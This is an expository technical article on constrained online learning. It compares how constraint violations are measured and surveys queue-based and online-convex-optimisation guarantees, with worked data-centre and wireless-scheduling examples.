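# Keeping AI agents within hard constraints while they learn in deployment

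## What a constraint guarantee means for an agent that keeps learning

Constrained online learning studies agents that act, observe the results and repeatedly adjust their policy (the rule that turns observations into actions), all under a limit on cost or danger. The subject draws on control theory, optimisation and machine learning. Most machine-learning systems learn before they are deployed, so they make their early mistakes in the laboratory, whereas an agent that keeps learning in deployment can damage real equipment or lose real money through its mistakes. A constraint guarantee is a mathematical statement about how often, or by how much, such an agent can exceed its limit. Its meaning depends heavily on how the excesses are added up.

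Liu and Liu (2024), in *Safe and Efficient Online Convex Optimization with Linear Budget Constraints*, simulated a controller for a group of data centres with server clusters in ten regions. Every hour the controller sets the fraction of service capacity to switch on in each region. More capacity shortens the delay for incoming jobs but uses more electricity, at prices the controller does not know in advance. It has to keep delays short while spending no more than 0.75 per hour on average (in normalised cost), or 540 over a 30-day month of 720 hours. Liu and Liu calibrated the prices on New York electricity data and generated the job traffic artificially. Their controller starts with a short phase of random settings, which would cost real money in service, because it can learn what capacity costs only by running servers and observing the charge.

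### Acting first, seeing the cost afterwards

In each round t, from 1 to T, the agent picks an action x_t from a known set. It then learns the loss f_t(x_t), here the total delay, and the value of the constraint function g_t(x_t), here the hour's bill minus 0.75. A value of zero or less means the hour stayed within budget, and a positive value is the overspend. Because the agent doesn't see g_t before acting, it can't solve for the best action that satisfies the constraint, and it may break the limit in some rounds even if its algorithm is sound.

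Papers differ in how much the agent sees after acting. In *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the agent sees the whole constraint function, so the controller would learn what every other setting would have cost that hour. Liu and Liu's controller sees only the bill for the setting it chose. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) adds measurement error, like that of an imprecise meter, which alone makes some guarantees impossible for any algorithm.

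Regret measures how well the agent does its actual job. It is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best single fixed action x* that respects the constraints, where "best" means best in hindsight:

Regret = [f_1(x_1) + … + f_T(x_T)] − [f_1(x*) + … + f_T(x*)]

Researchers usually report how fast regret grows with T. If it grows like √T, the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Over 720 hours, √T is about 27, or 0.037 per hour, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the problem. An agent that ignores its budget will often have negative regret, because extra servers always cut delay. A regret bound therefore means little without a bound on violations.

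The benchmark is a fixed action that "respects the constraints", which can mean on average or in every round. Suppose there is one region, electricity costs 0.5 in half the hours and 1.0 in the other half, and the limit is 0.75. Running at full capacity costs 0.75 on average, so it qualifies under the average reading. Under the every-round reading, the action must stay within the limit every hour, so it can use at most three quarters of capacity. Liu and Liu use the average reading. Aggarwal uses the every-round reading, as does *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) when an adversary may choose the constraints. The every-round benchmark is easier to match because fewer actions qualify, so the same √T regret may mean different things in two papers.

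Learning in service also differs from learning in a simulator that an engineer can reset. *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2024) gives two reasons to learn on the real system: a simulator may misrepresent the real dynamics (the "sim-to-real gap"), and a policy may fit its training environment so closely that it does badly anywhere else. But the real system runs without interruption. If a bad setting causes a backlog of jobs in a simulator, the engineer can clear it and start a new run. In a working data centre the backlog remains, and a reset may be very expensive or impossible.

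Guarantees also differ in the period they cover. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, aim for a finished policy that never causes a violation, and they assume that training takes place in simulation or some other contained setting. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the stricter problem of satisfying the constraints during training as well. Conversely, McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some methods limit the cost of learning but leave the resulting policy free to break the constraint. An agent that never stops learning has no finished policy, so it needs a guarantee that covers the whole run.

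### Adding up the violations

Write v_t for the constraint value g_t(x_t) that the agent actually incurs, and [a]₊ for a when a is positive and zero otherwise. Aggarwal sets out three measures side by side:

- Terminal violation is [v_1 + … + v_T]₊, the final overspend.
- Budget violation is the largest total of v_t over any run of consecutive rounds, or zero if no such total is positive.
- Hard violation is [v_1]₊ + … + [v_T]₊, the sum of the overspends alone.

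Terminal violation is never larger than budget violation, which is never larger than hard violation. Zero violation in every round (v_t ≤ 0 for all t) is a separate and stricter requirement.

Aggarwal's own example shows how far apart the three can be. Let the hourly values, in some small unit of money, alternate −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on for an even number of rounds T. The savings and the overspends sum to zero, so the terminal violation is 0. A single +1 hour is a run of length one with total 1, and any longer run that contains k overspends also contains at least k − 1 savings, so no run totals more than 1 and the budget violation is 1. Half the hours exceed the limit by 1 each, so the hard violation is T/2, or 360 over the month. The order of the values changes the budget violation and leaves the other two alone:

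| Hourly values over 720 hours | Terminal | Budget | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1, alternating | 0 | 1 | 360 |
| −1 for 360 hours, then +1 for 360 hours | 0 | 360 | 360 |
| +0.01 in every hour | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Suppose overspending draws on a battery that starts full, and underspending recharges it up to its capacity. Aggarwal shows that the battery covers every withdrawal exactly when its capacity is at least the budget violation. In the alternating month, a capacity of 1 is enough. In the second row of the table, the battery must hold 360, because the savings from the first half come when it is already full and are lost. Each round adds v_t to the battery's shortfall from full, and any negative result is set to zero. Many of the algorithms also rely on a counter of this kind, called a virtual queue.

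Budget violation is the natural measure for a battery or a credit line, and terminal violation suits a monthly invoice on which only the total matters. Neither works for collisions, since ten hours of careful driving do not undo a crash. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence that starts at −1000 and continues with a thousand values of +1. The running total never rises above zero, yet every round after the first breaks the constraint, so the hard violation is 1000.

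Even hard violation is a poor measure for constraints such as avoiding collisions. A small total doesn't imply that the constraint holds most of the time, although Guo and colleagues write that it does. In the third row of the table, the total is only 7.2, but every hour is over the limit. The sum also treats one overspend of 10 the same as ten overspends of 1. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, square each positive value before adding, so the single large breach counts as 100 and the ten small ones count as 10 in total. This makes sense when damage grows faster than the size of the breach. When any breach is a disaster, the agent should be required to have zero violation in every round.

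*Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) meets that demand for a constraint that stays the same over time, but only if the agent starts out knowing an action that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. It is hard to see how else the first round could be safe. The demand may also worsen performance. In the data-centre simulation, Liu and Liu compared their budget-based controller with one that keeps each decision inside an estimated safe set. Both stayed within the total budget, but the second had longer delays because it left budget unused. This is only one simulation, and Liu and Liu were testing their own method, though they did tune the other controller's initial period.

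A definition of violation can allow two more kinds of cancelling, the first of which is across runs. Liu and Liu define violation as the positive part of the *expected* total, so a controller that overspends by 20 in half of all months and underspends by 20 in the rest has a violation of zero. Their proof also bounds the overspend with high probability, which fixes much of this problem. Aggarwal takes the positive part within each run before averaging, which gives the same controller an expected terminal violation of 10. Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, argue that an average is not enough in safety-critical uses and look for bounds that hold with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen small δ.

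Slack on one constraint can also cancel out a violation of another. When there are several constraints, Zhang and colleagues define the violation in each round by summing the constraint values and then taking the positive part. An hour that exceeds its energy limit by 1 but has a slack of 1 on a second limit therefore counts as having no violation.

### Three meanings of "hard constraint"

Guo and colleagues call a constraint hard when satisfying it by a wide margin in one round cannot offset violating it in another. The agent may still violate the constraint, and its total violation may grow with the number of rounds, T, as long as it grows slowly.

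For McMahan and Zhu, a constraint guarantee means a limit that holds on every individual run, not just on average across runs. With probability one, the running total of costs must stay within the budget at every moment. Their example is a car, which needs fuel in its tank on each run, however much it would have on average. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, so it can offset earlier fuel use as long as it happens before the car needs the fuel. Liu and Liu's "hard budget" is similar. The run stops when the money is gone, so it cannot overspend, and the harm is measured as regret for the hours without service.

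For Wagner and colleagues, a hard constraint requires zero probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. They class avoiding collisions with people as a hard constraint, and a robot finishing its mission before its battery runs down as a soft one. McMahan and Zhu treat an empty tank as their main example of something that must never happen, so the two papers put nearly the same resource in opposite classes.

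A run can satisfy one of the three meanings and fail another. The alternating sequence never has a running total above zero, so it satisfies McMahan and Zhu's condition with a budget of zero, but its hard violation is T/2. A run with a single overspend of 1 has a hard violation of 1, which is excellent by Guo and colleagues' standard but fails Wagner and colleagues'. The abbreviation CCV is also ambiguous. Aggarwal uses it for terminal violation and notes that several other papers use it for the sum of positive parts.

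### Slack, prices, states and networks

Many proofs assume the Slater condition, which requires some action to satisfy every constraint with a positive margin. That is, there is an action x and a number ε > 0 with g_t(x) ≤ −ε in every round (when the constraints are random, the condition usually concerns their average). Zhang and colleagues interpret such an action as a conservative baseline policy, and suggest that operators often have one even when they do not know the best policy. For the data centre, it could be a lean setting that costs 0.65 per hour, with a margin of 0.10. The condition fails if the minimum load already uses the whole budget. The condition requires only that such an action exist, while the Polyak method above also requires the agent to know the action in advance.

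A designer can use a Lagrange multiplier to penalise overspending rather than forbid it. The designer adds the overspend g(x) to the loss f(x) and minimises f(x) + λg(x), where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. With λ = 2, a setting that costs 0.1 more is worth choosing only if it cuts delay by more than 0.2. If λ is too low, the controller overspends, and if it is too high, servers stand idle while jobs wait. Online algorithms therefore raise λ after an overspend and lower it after a saving. Guo and colleagues note that once λ has fallen to zero, nothing discourages a very aggressive action, and the hard violation can be large. Their algorithm keeps λ above a minimum. Wagner and colleagues report that where no violation is acceptable, small penalties leave the policy unsafe, large ones make it too cautious to complete its task, and the result is very sensitive to tuning.

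So far each hour's delay and bill have depended only on that hour's setting. In a real data centre, jobs left over from one hour add to the load of the next. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) describes this situation. It has states (such as the backlog in each region), actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward, and a cost with a limit. In the standard version, the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost under the limit.

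Aggarwal measures regret against a fixed action, using the losses that actually occurred rather than those that would have occurred had the agent always played that action. When there is a backlog, the two can differ greatly, so regret should instead be measured against a policy, using the states that policy would have reached.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint, and count a limit on expected total cost among the most popular. One reason is that total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so a multiplier can combine them into one objective. But a policy that incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten and ten times the limit in the tenth still satisfies this constraint, because its average cost equals the limit. Stricter versions in the survey require the total cost, or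 the cost of every step, to stay under the limit with probability one. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that the per-step version is impractical in a random environment, where the cost of a step may have no upper bound, and instead requires costs to stay under the limit with high probability.

When the limit is zero, a guarantee about the average run also holds for practically every individual run. Wagner and colleagues observe that if costs are never negative, their expected total can be zero only if practically every run has a total of zero.

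The last distinction is how the agent computes its action. An analytic policy solves a stated formula exactly. Liu and Liu's controller does this every hour, minimising a weighted sum of estimated delay, priced overspend and distance from the previous setting. *Learning Aided Optimization for Energy Harvesting Devices with Outdated State Information* (Yu and Neely, 2018) does the same for a wireless device that runs on harvested energy. To set the next power level, the device takes the current level, adds a step in the direction that would have raised the last round's usefulness, and subtracts a correction that grows as its running energy balance falls into deficit. It then moves the result to the nearest permitted value. These policies learn in that their inputs change with experience, but the rule stays fixed.

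A learned function approximator is a parametric model, usually a neural network, whose weights are adjusted in training until its outputs work well on the data. In the data centre, a network could take in prices and backlogs and output the ten capacity settings directly. It can learn patterns that nobody wrote into a formula. However, Wigmore and colleagues warn that neural networks extrapolate poorly to inputs unlike their training data, such as a backlog longer than any they were trained on. A formula applies in the same way to a backlog of ten jobs or ten million, and a proof about it can use the fact that the chosen action minimises a known expression. A network's output may be close to that minimum on familiar states and far from it on others.

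## Proofs from queue stability

The oldest proofs about controllers that compute each action from a formula come from communication networks, where engineers wanted to limit a queue of packets rather than an overspend.

### From packets to overspending

In 1992, Leandros Tassiulas and Anthony Ephremides studied radio networks in which neighbouring links interfere, so only certain sets of links can transmit at once. Packets arrive at random and wait in a queue at each link. In every time slot, the scheduler must choose a set of links without knowing the arrival rates. Their rule is now known as MaxWeight. In its simplest form, it multiplies each link's queue length by the number of packets the link could send in that slot, then picks the permitted set with the largest total. Suppose two links interfere, and the first has 10 packets waiting and can send 1, while the second has 3 waiting and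 can send 4. The products are 10 and 12, so the second link transmits. Tassiulas and Ephremides proved that the rule keeps every queue stable whenever the arrival rates are strictly within the range that some scheduler could serve, even one that knows the rates.

Michael Neely's 2010 book, *Stochastic Network Optimization*, sets out two extensions. One adds a penalty to the rule, such as transmission power, so that the scheduler keeps the queues stable while keeping the penalty low. The other applies the rule to virtual queues, which exist only as numbers in the controller's memory. In the data centre, money spent each hour counts as packets arriving, and the allowance of 0.75 counts as packets served. An hour that costs 0.90 lengthens the queue by 0.15, and an hour that costs 0.65 shortens it by 0.10, though never below zero. If the virtual queue stays short over a long run, average spending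 can't exceed the allowance by much.

### The guarantee, line by line

The classical argument assumes that prices and traffic come independently from the same distribution in every round, and that the controller sees each round's prices and traffic before it acts. Cayci, Zheng and Eryilmaz (2021), in *A Lyapunov-Based Methodology for Constrained Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, point out that the second assumption excludes online learning. The refinements described later drop that assumption.

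For some concrete numbers, let the hourly bill range from 0.65 in the lean setting to 1.50, so that g_t(x_t) lies between −0.10 and 0.75, and let the hourly loss vary by at most 1. The queue starts at Q(1) = 0 and follows

Q(t+1) = max(Q(t) + g_t(x_t), 0).

A maximum is at least as large as either of its entries, so g_t(x_t) ≤ Q(t+1) − Q(t). When we add this up over all rounds, the intermediate queue lengths cancel:

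g_1(x_1) + … + g_T(x_T) ≤ Q(T+1).

The total overspend is therefore at most the final queue. The same sum bounds the overspend over any run of consecutive rounds. The longest queue reached equals the budget violation, because the queue updates in the same way as the battery's shortfall. The queue doesn't limit hard violation, as the month that alternates between −1 and +1 shows.

The next task is to keep the queue short. Let L(t) = Q(t)²/2. Replacing a negative number with zero can only reduce its square, so Q(t+1)² ≤ (Q(t) + g_t(x_t))². Expanding and halving gives

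L(t+1) − L(t) ≤ Q(t)·g_t(x_t) + B,

where B is half the largest possible value of g_t(x_t)², or 0.28 here. The left side is the Lyapunov drift. On the right, the product means that an overspend counts for more when the queue is already long. MaxWeight minimises the sum of such products over the links of a network.

The controller also cares about its loss, so it picks the action x that minimises

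V·f_t(x) + Q(t)·g_t(x),

where V > 0 sets how much the loss matters. This is the drift-plus-penalty rule. Whatever alternative action we name, the chosen one scores at least as well on this expression, and the proof exploits this twice.

The first comparison is with the best policy that meets the constraint on average. Call its average loss f*. The queue depends only on past rounds, and this round's prices are independent of the past, so the expected product of queue and constraint value under that policy is at most zero. The expected drift plus V times the expected loss is then at most B + V·f*. Summed over T rounds, the drifts collapse to L(T+1) − L(1), which isn't negative. Dividing by V·T gives

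average expected loss ≤ f* + B/V.

The second comparison is with an action that meets the constraint with margin ε, as the Slater condition requires. In the lean setting, ε = 0.10. This comparison shows that the expected drift is at most B + V·F − ε·Q(t), where F is the range of the loss. The drift is negative once the queue exceeds (B + V·F)/ε, so the queue settles at a length of order V/ε. The queue can still grow longer in individual runs, and Cayci and colleagues, like many others, control these excursions with a result Bruce Hajek published in 1982.

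A larger V brings the loss closer to the best possible but lengthens the queue. Setting V = √T makes both regret and total overspend grow like √T. For the 720-hour month, that makes V about 27 and gives an excellent loss bound of 7.5 over the whole month. The queue threshold is 271, which is a poor guarantee because it is half the month's budget of 540. With V = 5, the threshold drops to 53 and the loss bound rises to about 40. Over ten years with V = √T, the threshold is 4.5% of the budget. A real controller may do much better than these worst-case figures, but a √T bound can guarantee very little over a short run.

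Without the Slater condition, the first comparison still gives a limit, though a weaker one over long runs. The expected value of L(T+1) is at most (B + V·F)·T, so the expected queue is at most the square root of 2(B + V·F)·T. With V = √T, this limit grows like T^(3/4). For the single month it is 198, less than the 271 that relied on the margin. The Slater bound is tighter only after about 2,500 hours.

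### The queue as a price

Dividing the drift-plus-penalty expression by V gives f_t(x) + (Q(t)/V)·g_t(x), so Q(t)/V is a Lagrange multiplier λ. Each round, λ changes by g_t(x_t)/V but cannot fall below zero.

Kim and Lee (2023), in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, work out the correspondence for a version in which the controller observes each round's loss and constraint only after acting. The action update is identical to that of a standard method that adjusts the action and multiplier by small gradient steps. The price update has one extra term, an estimate of how much the constraint value will change when the controller moves to its next action.

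A price based on past overspending starts at zero and rises only when the controller overspends. Suppose the data centre stops overspending once the price λ reaches 2. With V = 27, the queue must grow to 54 before λ reaches 2, so the controller first overspends by a tenth of the monthly budget.

*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) analyses this delay for cellular base stations with a fixed energy budget. In its simplified case, one station gains a fixed amount G from each slot in which it is active, and it switches on whenever the queue is below G. Suppose G = 30 and the station may be active in at most 60% of slots. An active slot uses 1 unit against an allowance of 0.6, so the queue grows by 0.4 per slot and needs 75 slots to reach 30. Over a horizon of 100 slots, the budget covers only 60 active slots. It runs out at slot 60, when the queue has reached only 24 and the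 rule would still keep the station on.

If a separate cut-off enforces the budget, the station is off for the last 40 slots. Without one, it runs until about slot 75 and then for about 60% of the remaining slots, for a total of roughly 90. The overspend of 30 equals the final queue because the queue was never empty. Over 10,000 slots, the same overspend would be only 0.5% of the budget.

Jeong and colleagues found the same delay in larger simulations, with three base stations and 20 users. They ran a greedy controller, which applies the drift-plus-penalty formula without any learned policy. The allowance was again 60%, the horizon was 10,000 slots, and a cut-off enforced the budget. The stations used up their energy early, and in 38% of slots no station was active. To see how late the price took effect, the researchers averaged the product of queue length and excess spending. A station that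 stays on until its budget runs out would score 96, 240, 480 and 960 at horizons of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 slots. The controller scored 96, 240, 463 and 623. The price therefore had practically no effect at the two shortest horizons, but the score at 20,000 slots suggests that it had begun to work before the energy ran out.

One remedy is to multiply the price by a constant. With a factor of 4, the station in the small example starts to hold back after about 19 slots. But this is the same as dividing V by 4, so the guaranteed loss gap is four times as large. A learned policy may also cut back early because its training included the consequences of a rising queue, and the experiments on neural policies test this. The price can also be carried over from earlier runs. Jeong and colleagues' Lagrangian methods do this by updating the multipliers after each training episode, which requires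 a system that can run many episodes before the constraint matters.

### Constant violation under a fixed constraint

*A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations* (Yu and Neely, 2016) keeps regret at order √T and reduces the total constraint violation to a constant that doesn't grow with T. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang first studied this relaxed problem in 2012. They reached √T regret with violation of order T^(3/4) and asked whether a simple algorithm could do better. In Yu and Neely's setting, the losses can change arbitrarily, and the controller sees each loss only after acting. But the constraint function g must be known and the same in every round, the losses and g must be convex, and the Slater condition must hold.

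Their queue counts overspending multiplied by γ = T^(1/4), and its floor is the size of the latest saving instead of zero:

Q(t+1) = max(Q(t) + γ·g(x_t), −γ·g(x_t)).

The next action minimises the sum of three terms: a linear approximation to the most recent loss, the weighted constraint [Q(t+1) + γ·g(x_t)]·γ·g(x), and α times the squared distance from the current action. The third term, with α of order √T, keeps the moves small.

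In the classical proof, every round adds a constant B, so the bound on total loss contains B·T/V, which stays small only if V is large and the price moves slowly. Yu and Neely's rule improves on this by preventing the accumulation. The extra γ·g(x_t) in the bracket acts as a forecast of the next constraint value, and it is nearly right because the constraint is fixed and the moves are small. The squared terms from successive rounds then cancel, except for those at the two ends of the run, so the price can move much faster. In the data-centre month, one unit of overspend raises the price by γ² = √T, or about 27, while the classical rule with V = 27 raises it by 1/27.

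Yu and Neely show that the queue stays at order T^(1/4). Since the queue counts overspend multiplied by T^(1/4), the overspend itself stays bounded. Dividing their queue bound by γ gives

total overspend ≤ 2G + [½(β² + 1)R² + 2G²]/ε + 2DR/(ε√T).

G is the largest size of g (no longer the base station's gain), R is the greatest distance between two permitted actions, and β and D are the steepest slopes of the constraint and the loss. With G = 0.75, ε = 0.10, and R, β and D all equal to 1, the bound for a month is about 23.5, compared with 271 for the classical rule. The regret bound is about 70, much worse than 7.5, but the controller now has to act before the hour's traffic is known.

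When the constraint is known and fixed, a controller could avoid violations by moving each proposed action to the nearest one that satisfies it. Yu and Neely allow violations to save computation, because with many complicated constraints, finding that nearest point means solving a sizeable optimisation problem in every round. An operator who has enough computing power, and for whom every breach matters, has little reason to accept even a constant violation. The next section covers these projection methods.

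### Tightening

The queue can also track a stricter constraint, g_t(x) + δ ≤ 0, for some small δ > 0. The total overspend is then at most Q(T+1) − δ·T, by the first step of the proof. If the queue grows like √T, choosing δ as a large enough multiple of 1/√T makes this bound zero or negative.

The stricter constraint can be met by following the best policy for the original one, but using the Slater action instead for a fraction δ/ε of the time. This raises the loss by at most δ·F/ε per round, which again adds up to order √T. It only works if δ is smaller than ε. In the data-centre month with V = 27, cancelling a queue of 271 would take a tightening of 0.38 per hour. The lean setting has a margin of only 0.10, so no permitted setting could meet the tightened constraint.

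POND (Pessimistic-Optimistic oNline Dispatching), which Xin Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies tightening to problems where the controller doesn't know the distributions of arrivals, rewards and costs. It is pessimistic about the constraint, which it tightens, and optimistic about rewards, adding a bonus to the estimates for options with little data so that it tries them. It reaches √T regret with constant violation.

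Cayci and colleagues use the same idea in an algorithm called LyOn. Their controller repeatedly chooses among K options, each with an unknown random reward, cost and penalty, and the run ends when the total cost reaches a budget. The average penalty per unit of budget must stay below a limit. In one example, a transmitter has a fixed amount of energy and must limit late packets. If the controller knows the statistics, the regret is of order (δ + 1/V) times the budget, and the excess penalty is of order V divided by the budget, minus δ. With V equal to the square root of the budget and δ a suitable multiple of 1/V, the excess disappears once the budget is large enough. Learning the statistics adds only logarithmic factors and a dependence on K. The penalty limit holds in expectation over the whole run, so late packets can still bunch together.

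The settings for POND and LyOn depend on the length or budget of the run, which makes them awkward to use for an agent with no planned end date. Kim and Lee solve this with a rule they call conservative drift-plus-penalty, which sets V = √t and the tightening to C/√t in round t, for a constant C. The losses may change arbitrarily, but the constraints must come independently from one distribution and satisfy the Slater condition on average. Kim and Lee prove √T expected regret, and that the expected total violation is zero or less at every horizon beyond some fixed round.

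That fixed round can be extremely late. Kim and Lee's theorem requires C to exceed an expression that contains 1/ε, and with the data-centre numbers C must be at least about 513. The proof's argument that a long queue tends to shrink starts only at round (2C/ε)², when the tightening C/√t has fallen to half the Slater margin. Here that is round 105 million, or about 12,000 years of hourly decisions. The constants are probably very loose, but at this margin the theorem guarantees nothing within the life of a data centre. Even where it applies, it covers only the expected total, so savings in some hours or runs can cancel overspending in others.

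### A queue with a floor and a ceiling

None of these queues controls hard violation, because underspending shortens them. Wang, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning*, change the update so that it doesn't. Their algorithm, COLDQ, uses

Q_t = max((1 − η)·Q_{t−1} + [g_t(x_t)]₊, γ).

Only constraint violations are added to the queue, so slack in one round can't offset a violation in another. The floor γ keeps the penalty weight positive, as in Guo and colleagues' algorithm. Shrinking the queue by a fraction η each round keeps it at or below G/η. This bound doesn't depend on the Slater condition, so the proof also covers equality constraints, which allow no slack.

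Wang and colleagues set η = 1/T and γ to a constant times T. If the constant is 0.5 and G = 0.75, the queue lies between 360 and 540 throughout the month, so it is large from the first round and doesn't need to build up. Each action minimises the sum of an approximate loss, a penalty for moving far, and the queue times the positive part of the previous round's constraint. Because the queue gives that constraint so much weight, the controller stays close to satisfying it, and most of the remaining violation comes from changes in the constraint between rounds.

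Suppose the largest changes in the constraint function from each round to the next add up to a total that grows like T^a over the run, for some a between 0 and 1. COLDQ's hard violation then also grows at most like T^a, with √T regret against a fixed action that satisfies every round's constraint. For a fixed constraint, a is zero and the hard violation is bounded by a constant. When electricity prices drift slowly, a is small. But if each hour's price is independent of the last, the total change grows like T and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

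Wang and colleagues present T^a as an improvement on the √T·log T bound that Sinha and Vaze obtained in 2024 with a surrogate-loss method, but it is better only when a is at most one half. Wang and colleagues' experiment with changing constraints draws a new constraint from a uniform distribution in every round, so a = 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing useful. COLDQ still had over 40% less hard violation than Guo and colleagues' algorithm, with no increase in loss. The method can therefore work well where its proof gives no useful guarantee, though this is a single synthetic test by its designers. COLDQ needs to see the whole constraint function after each round.

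| Rule | Constraint function | Slater condition | Violation measured | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical drift-plus-penalty, V = √T | Random, visible before acting | Yes | Expected total | √T |
| Modified queue with floor | Fixed and known | Yes | Terminal | Constant |
| LyOn | Random, unknown statistics | Yes | Expected average penalty | Zero for a large enough budget |
| Conservative drift-plus-penalty | Random, visible after acting | Yes | Expected total | Zero after a fixed round |
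| COLDQ | Any, visible after acting | No | Hard | T^a, where a measures total change |

All five have regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors in LyOn. The proofs also rely on the controller finding the exact minimiser in each round. A later section covers what happens when a neural network finds only an approximate one.

### When conditions change abruptly

All of these guarantees assume that some policy can meet the constraint. *On the Robustness of Age for Learning-Based Wireless Scheduling in Unknown Environments* (Steiger and Li, 2026) studies what happens when no policy can do so for a while. Its controller collects readings from wireless sensors, each of which needs a minimum rate of successful transmissions. Each sensor has a virtual queue of delivery requests. Requests arrive slightly faster than the required rate, and each successful transmission removes one. The usual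 rule picks the sensors with the largest sum of queue length and a weighted estimate of channel quality. Steiger and Li replace the queue length with the age of the oldest outstanding request.

The paper's main simulation has two sensors, only one of which can transmit in each slot. Each sensor's transmissions succeed 90% of the time, and the required rates are 0.8 and 0.1. One sixth of the way through the run, the first sensor's success rate drops to 50%, so its requirement becomes impossible to meet. The channel recovers two thirds of the way through. The queue-length rule concentrated on the first sensor, whose queue kept growing, and neglected the second, whose requirement it could easily have met. It didn't return to normal service before the run ended. The age-based rule kept serving the second sensor throughout and recovered quickly once the channel improved.

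The difference arises because the two measures grow at different rates. A neglected sensor's queue lengthens only as fast as new requests arrive, about 0.1 per slot for the second sensor. The age of its oldest request grows by 1 in every slot, however low the requirement, so it soon catches up with the age of the first sensor's oldest request. A success then removes that request, and the age falls by the time between its arrival and the next request's, about ten slots on average.

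The failure to recover is partly due to the test's design. While the channel is bad and only the first sensor transmits, its queue grows by about 0.3 per slot and the other by 0.1, so the gap widens by 0.2 per slot. After the channel recovers, the first queue shrinks by 0.1 per slot while the other still grows by 0.1, so the gap closes at the same rate. The second sensor must therefore wait about as long after the recovery as the disruption lasted. The disruption took up half the run, and only a third of the run remained afterwards. The requirements also use all the available capacity even in good conditions (0.8/0.9 + 0.1/0.9 = 1), which leaves no slack to clear the combined backlog. With slack and more time, a queue-length rule should recover eventually. But a fault in the first constraint would still leave the second unmet for a long time, which is a serious defect in a deployed agent.

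Steiger and Li prove guarantees for the age-based rule only under stable conditions. Under those conditions, the rule meets each required rate over any window of a certain length, but that length must be of the same order as the whole run to achieve regret of about √T. The evidence on abrupt change comes from simulations, one of which used recorded wireless signals and gave similar results. They leave a proof for this case to future work.

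## Proofs from online convex optimisation

Virtual queues control constraint violations by keeping a running total of them small. Proofs from online convex optimisation instead track the distance between the learner's action and the best fixed action x*. These proofs require the losses and constraints to be convex. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If two actions satisfy a convex constraint, so does every action on the line segment between them.

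### Gradient steps and projection

Martin Zinkevich published the basic algorithm, online gradient descent, in 2003. After each round, the learner computes the gradient ∇f_t(x_t), the direction in which the latest loss rises fastest, and takes a step of size η in the opposite direction. If the step leaves the permitted set K, the learner moves to the nearest point of K, a move known as projection:

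x_{t+1} = the point of K nearest to x_t − η∇f_t(x_t).

Let D be the largest distance between two permitted actions, and let G now be the steepest slope of any loss or constraint. Convexity implies that after the gradient step, the squared distance to x* is at most

‖x_t − x*‖² − 2η[f_t(x_t) − f_t(x*)] + η²G².

Projecting onto K can't increase this distance, because x* lies in K. So in any round where the learner does worse than x*, it also moves closer to x*, apart from the small error η²G². The squared distance starts at no more than D² and can't fall below zero. Adding up the rounds gives

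Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

which equals GD√T when η = D/(G√T). Over a million rounds, that is a thousandth of GD per round, where GD is the most that a loss can differ between two permitted actions.

The learner must know the permitted set K before it acts, but the data-centre controller learns it only afterwards, from the bill. For example, running a single region at full capacity might cost 0.75 in one hour, which is exactly the allowance. Projecting onto that hour's permitted set leaves the controller at full capacity. If the cost then rises to 1.00, the controller overspends by 0.25.

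### Constraints that hold in the long run

Like Yu and Neely after them, Mahdavi, Jin and Yang avoided projection to save computation in *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011; journal version 2012). Their constraints were fixed and known in advance, but projecting onto some sets of matrices takes a full eigenvalue decomposition in every round. They therefore required the constraints to hold only over the run as a whole, and later work on long-term constraints started from this relaxed problem.

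Mahdavi and colleagues proved that the obvious method, running gradient descent on the loss plus a fixed penalty for overspending, does not work in general. For any fixed penalty, there are losses and a constraint for which either regret or violation grows in proportion to T. Suppose each extra unit of capacity uses 1 unit of the budget and reduces the loss by 2, while the penalty is 1 per unit of overspend. Each unit of overspend then lowers the sum by 1, so the controller settles at full capacity however long it runs.

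They reached the T^(3/4) violation mentioned earlier by adjusting the penalty in response to past violations, as a virtual queue does. Over a million rounds, that bound is about 32,000, ignoring constants. Tightening the constraint could reduce the terminal violation to zero, but the regret then rose from order √T to order T^(3/4). For constraints made up of finitely many linear inequalities, another of their algorithms achieved order T^(2/3) for both regret and violation.

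### Penalties that ignore slack

The squared measure of Yuan and Lamperski rules out cancelling, but their bound covers only fixed constraints. Guo and colleagues bounded hard violation for constraints that may change arbitrarily. Their algorithm, RECOO (Rectified Online Optimization), chooses the action x that minimises

∇f_{t−1}(x_{t−1})·x + W_{t−1}·[g_{t−1}(x)]₊ + √(t−1)·‖x − x_{t−1}‖².

The first term approximates the last loss, and the third discourages large moves. The middle term ignores slack, as COLDQ's queue does. The weight W_t rises after each violation and is always at least t^(1+ε) for a chosen ε > 0, so the penalty becomes severe over time even if the learner has never broken the constraint.

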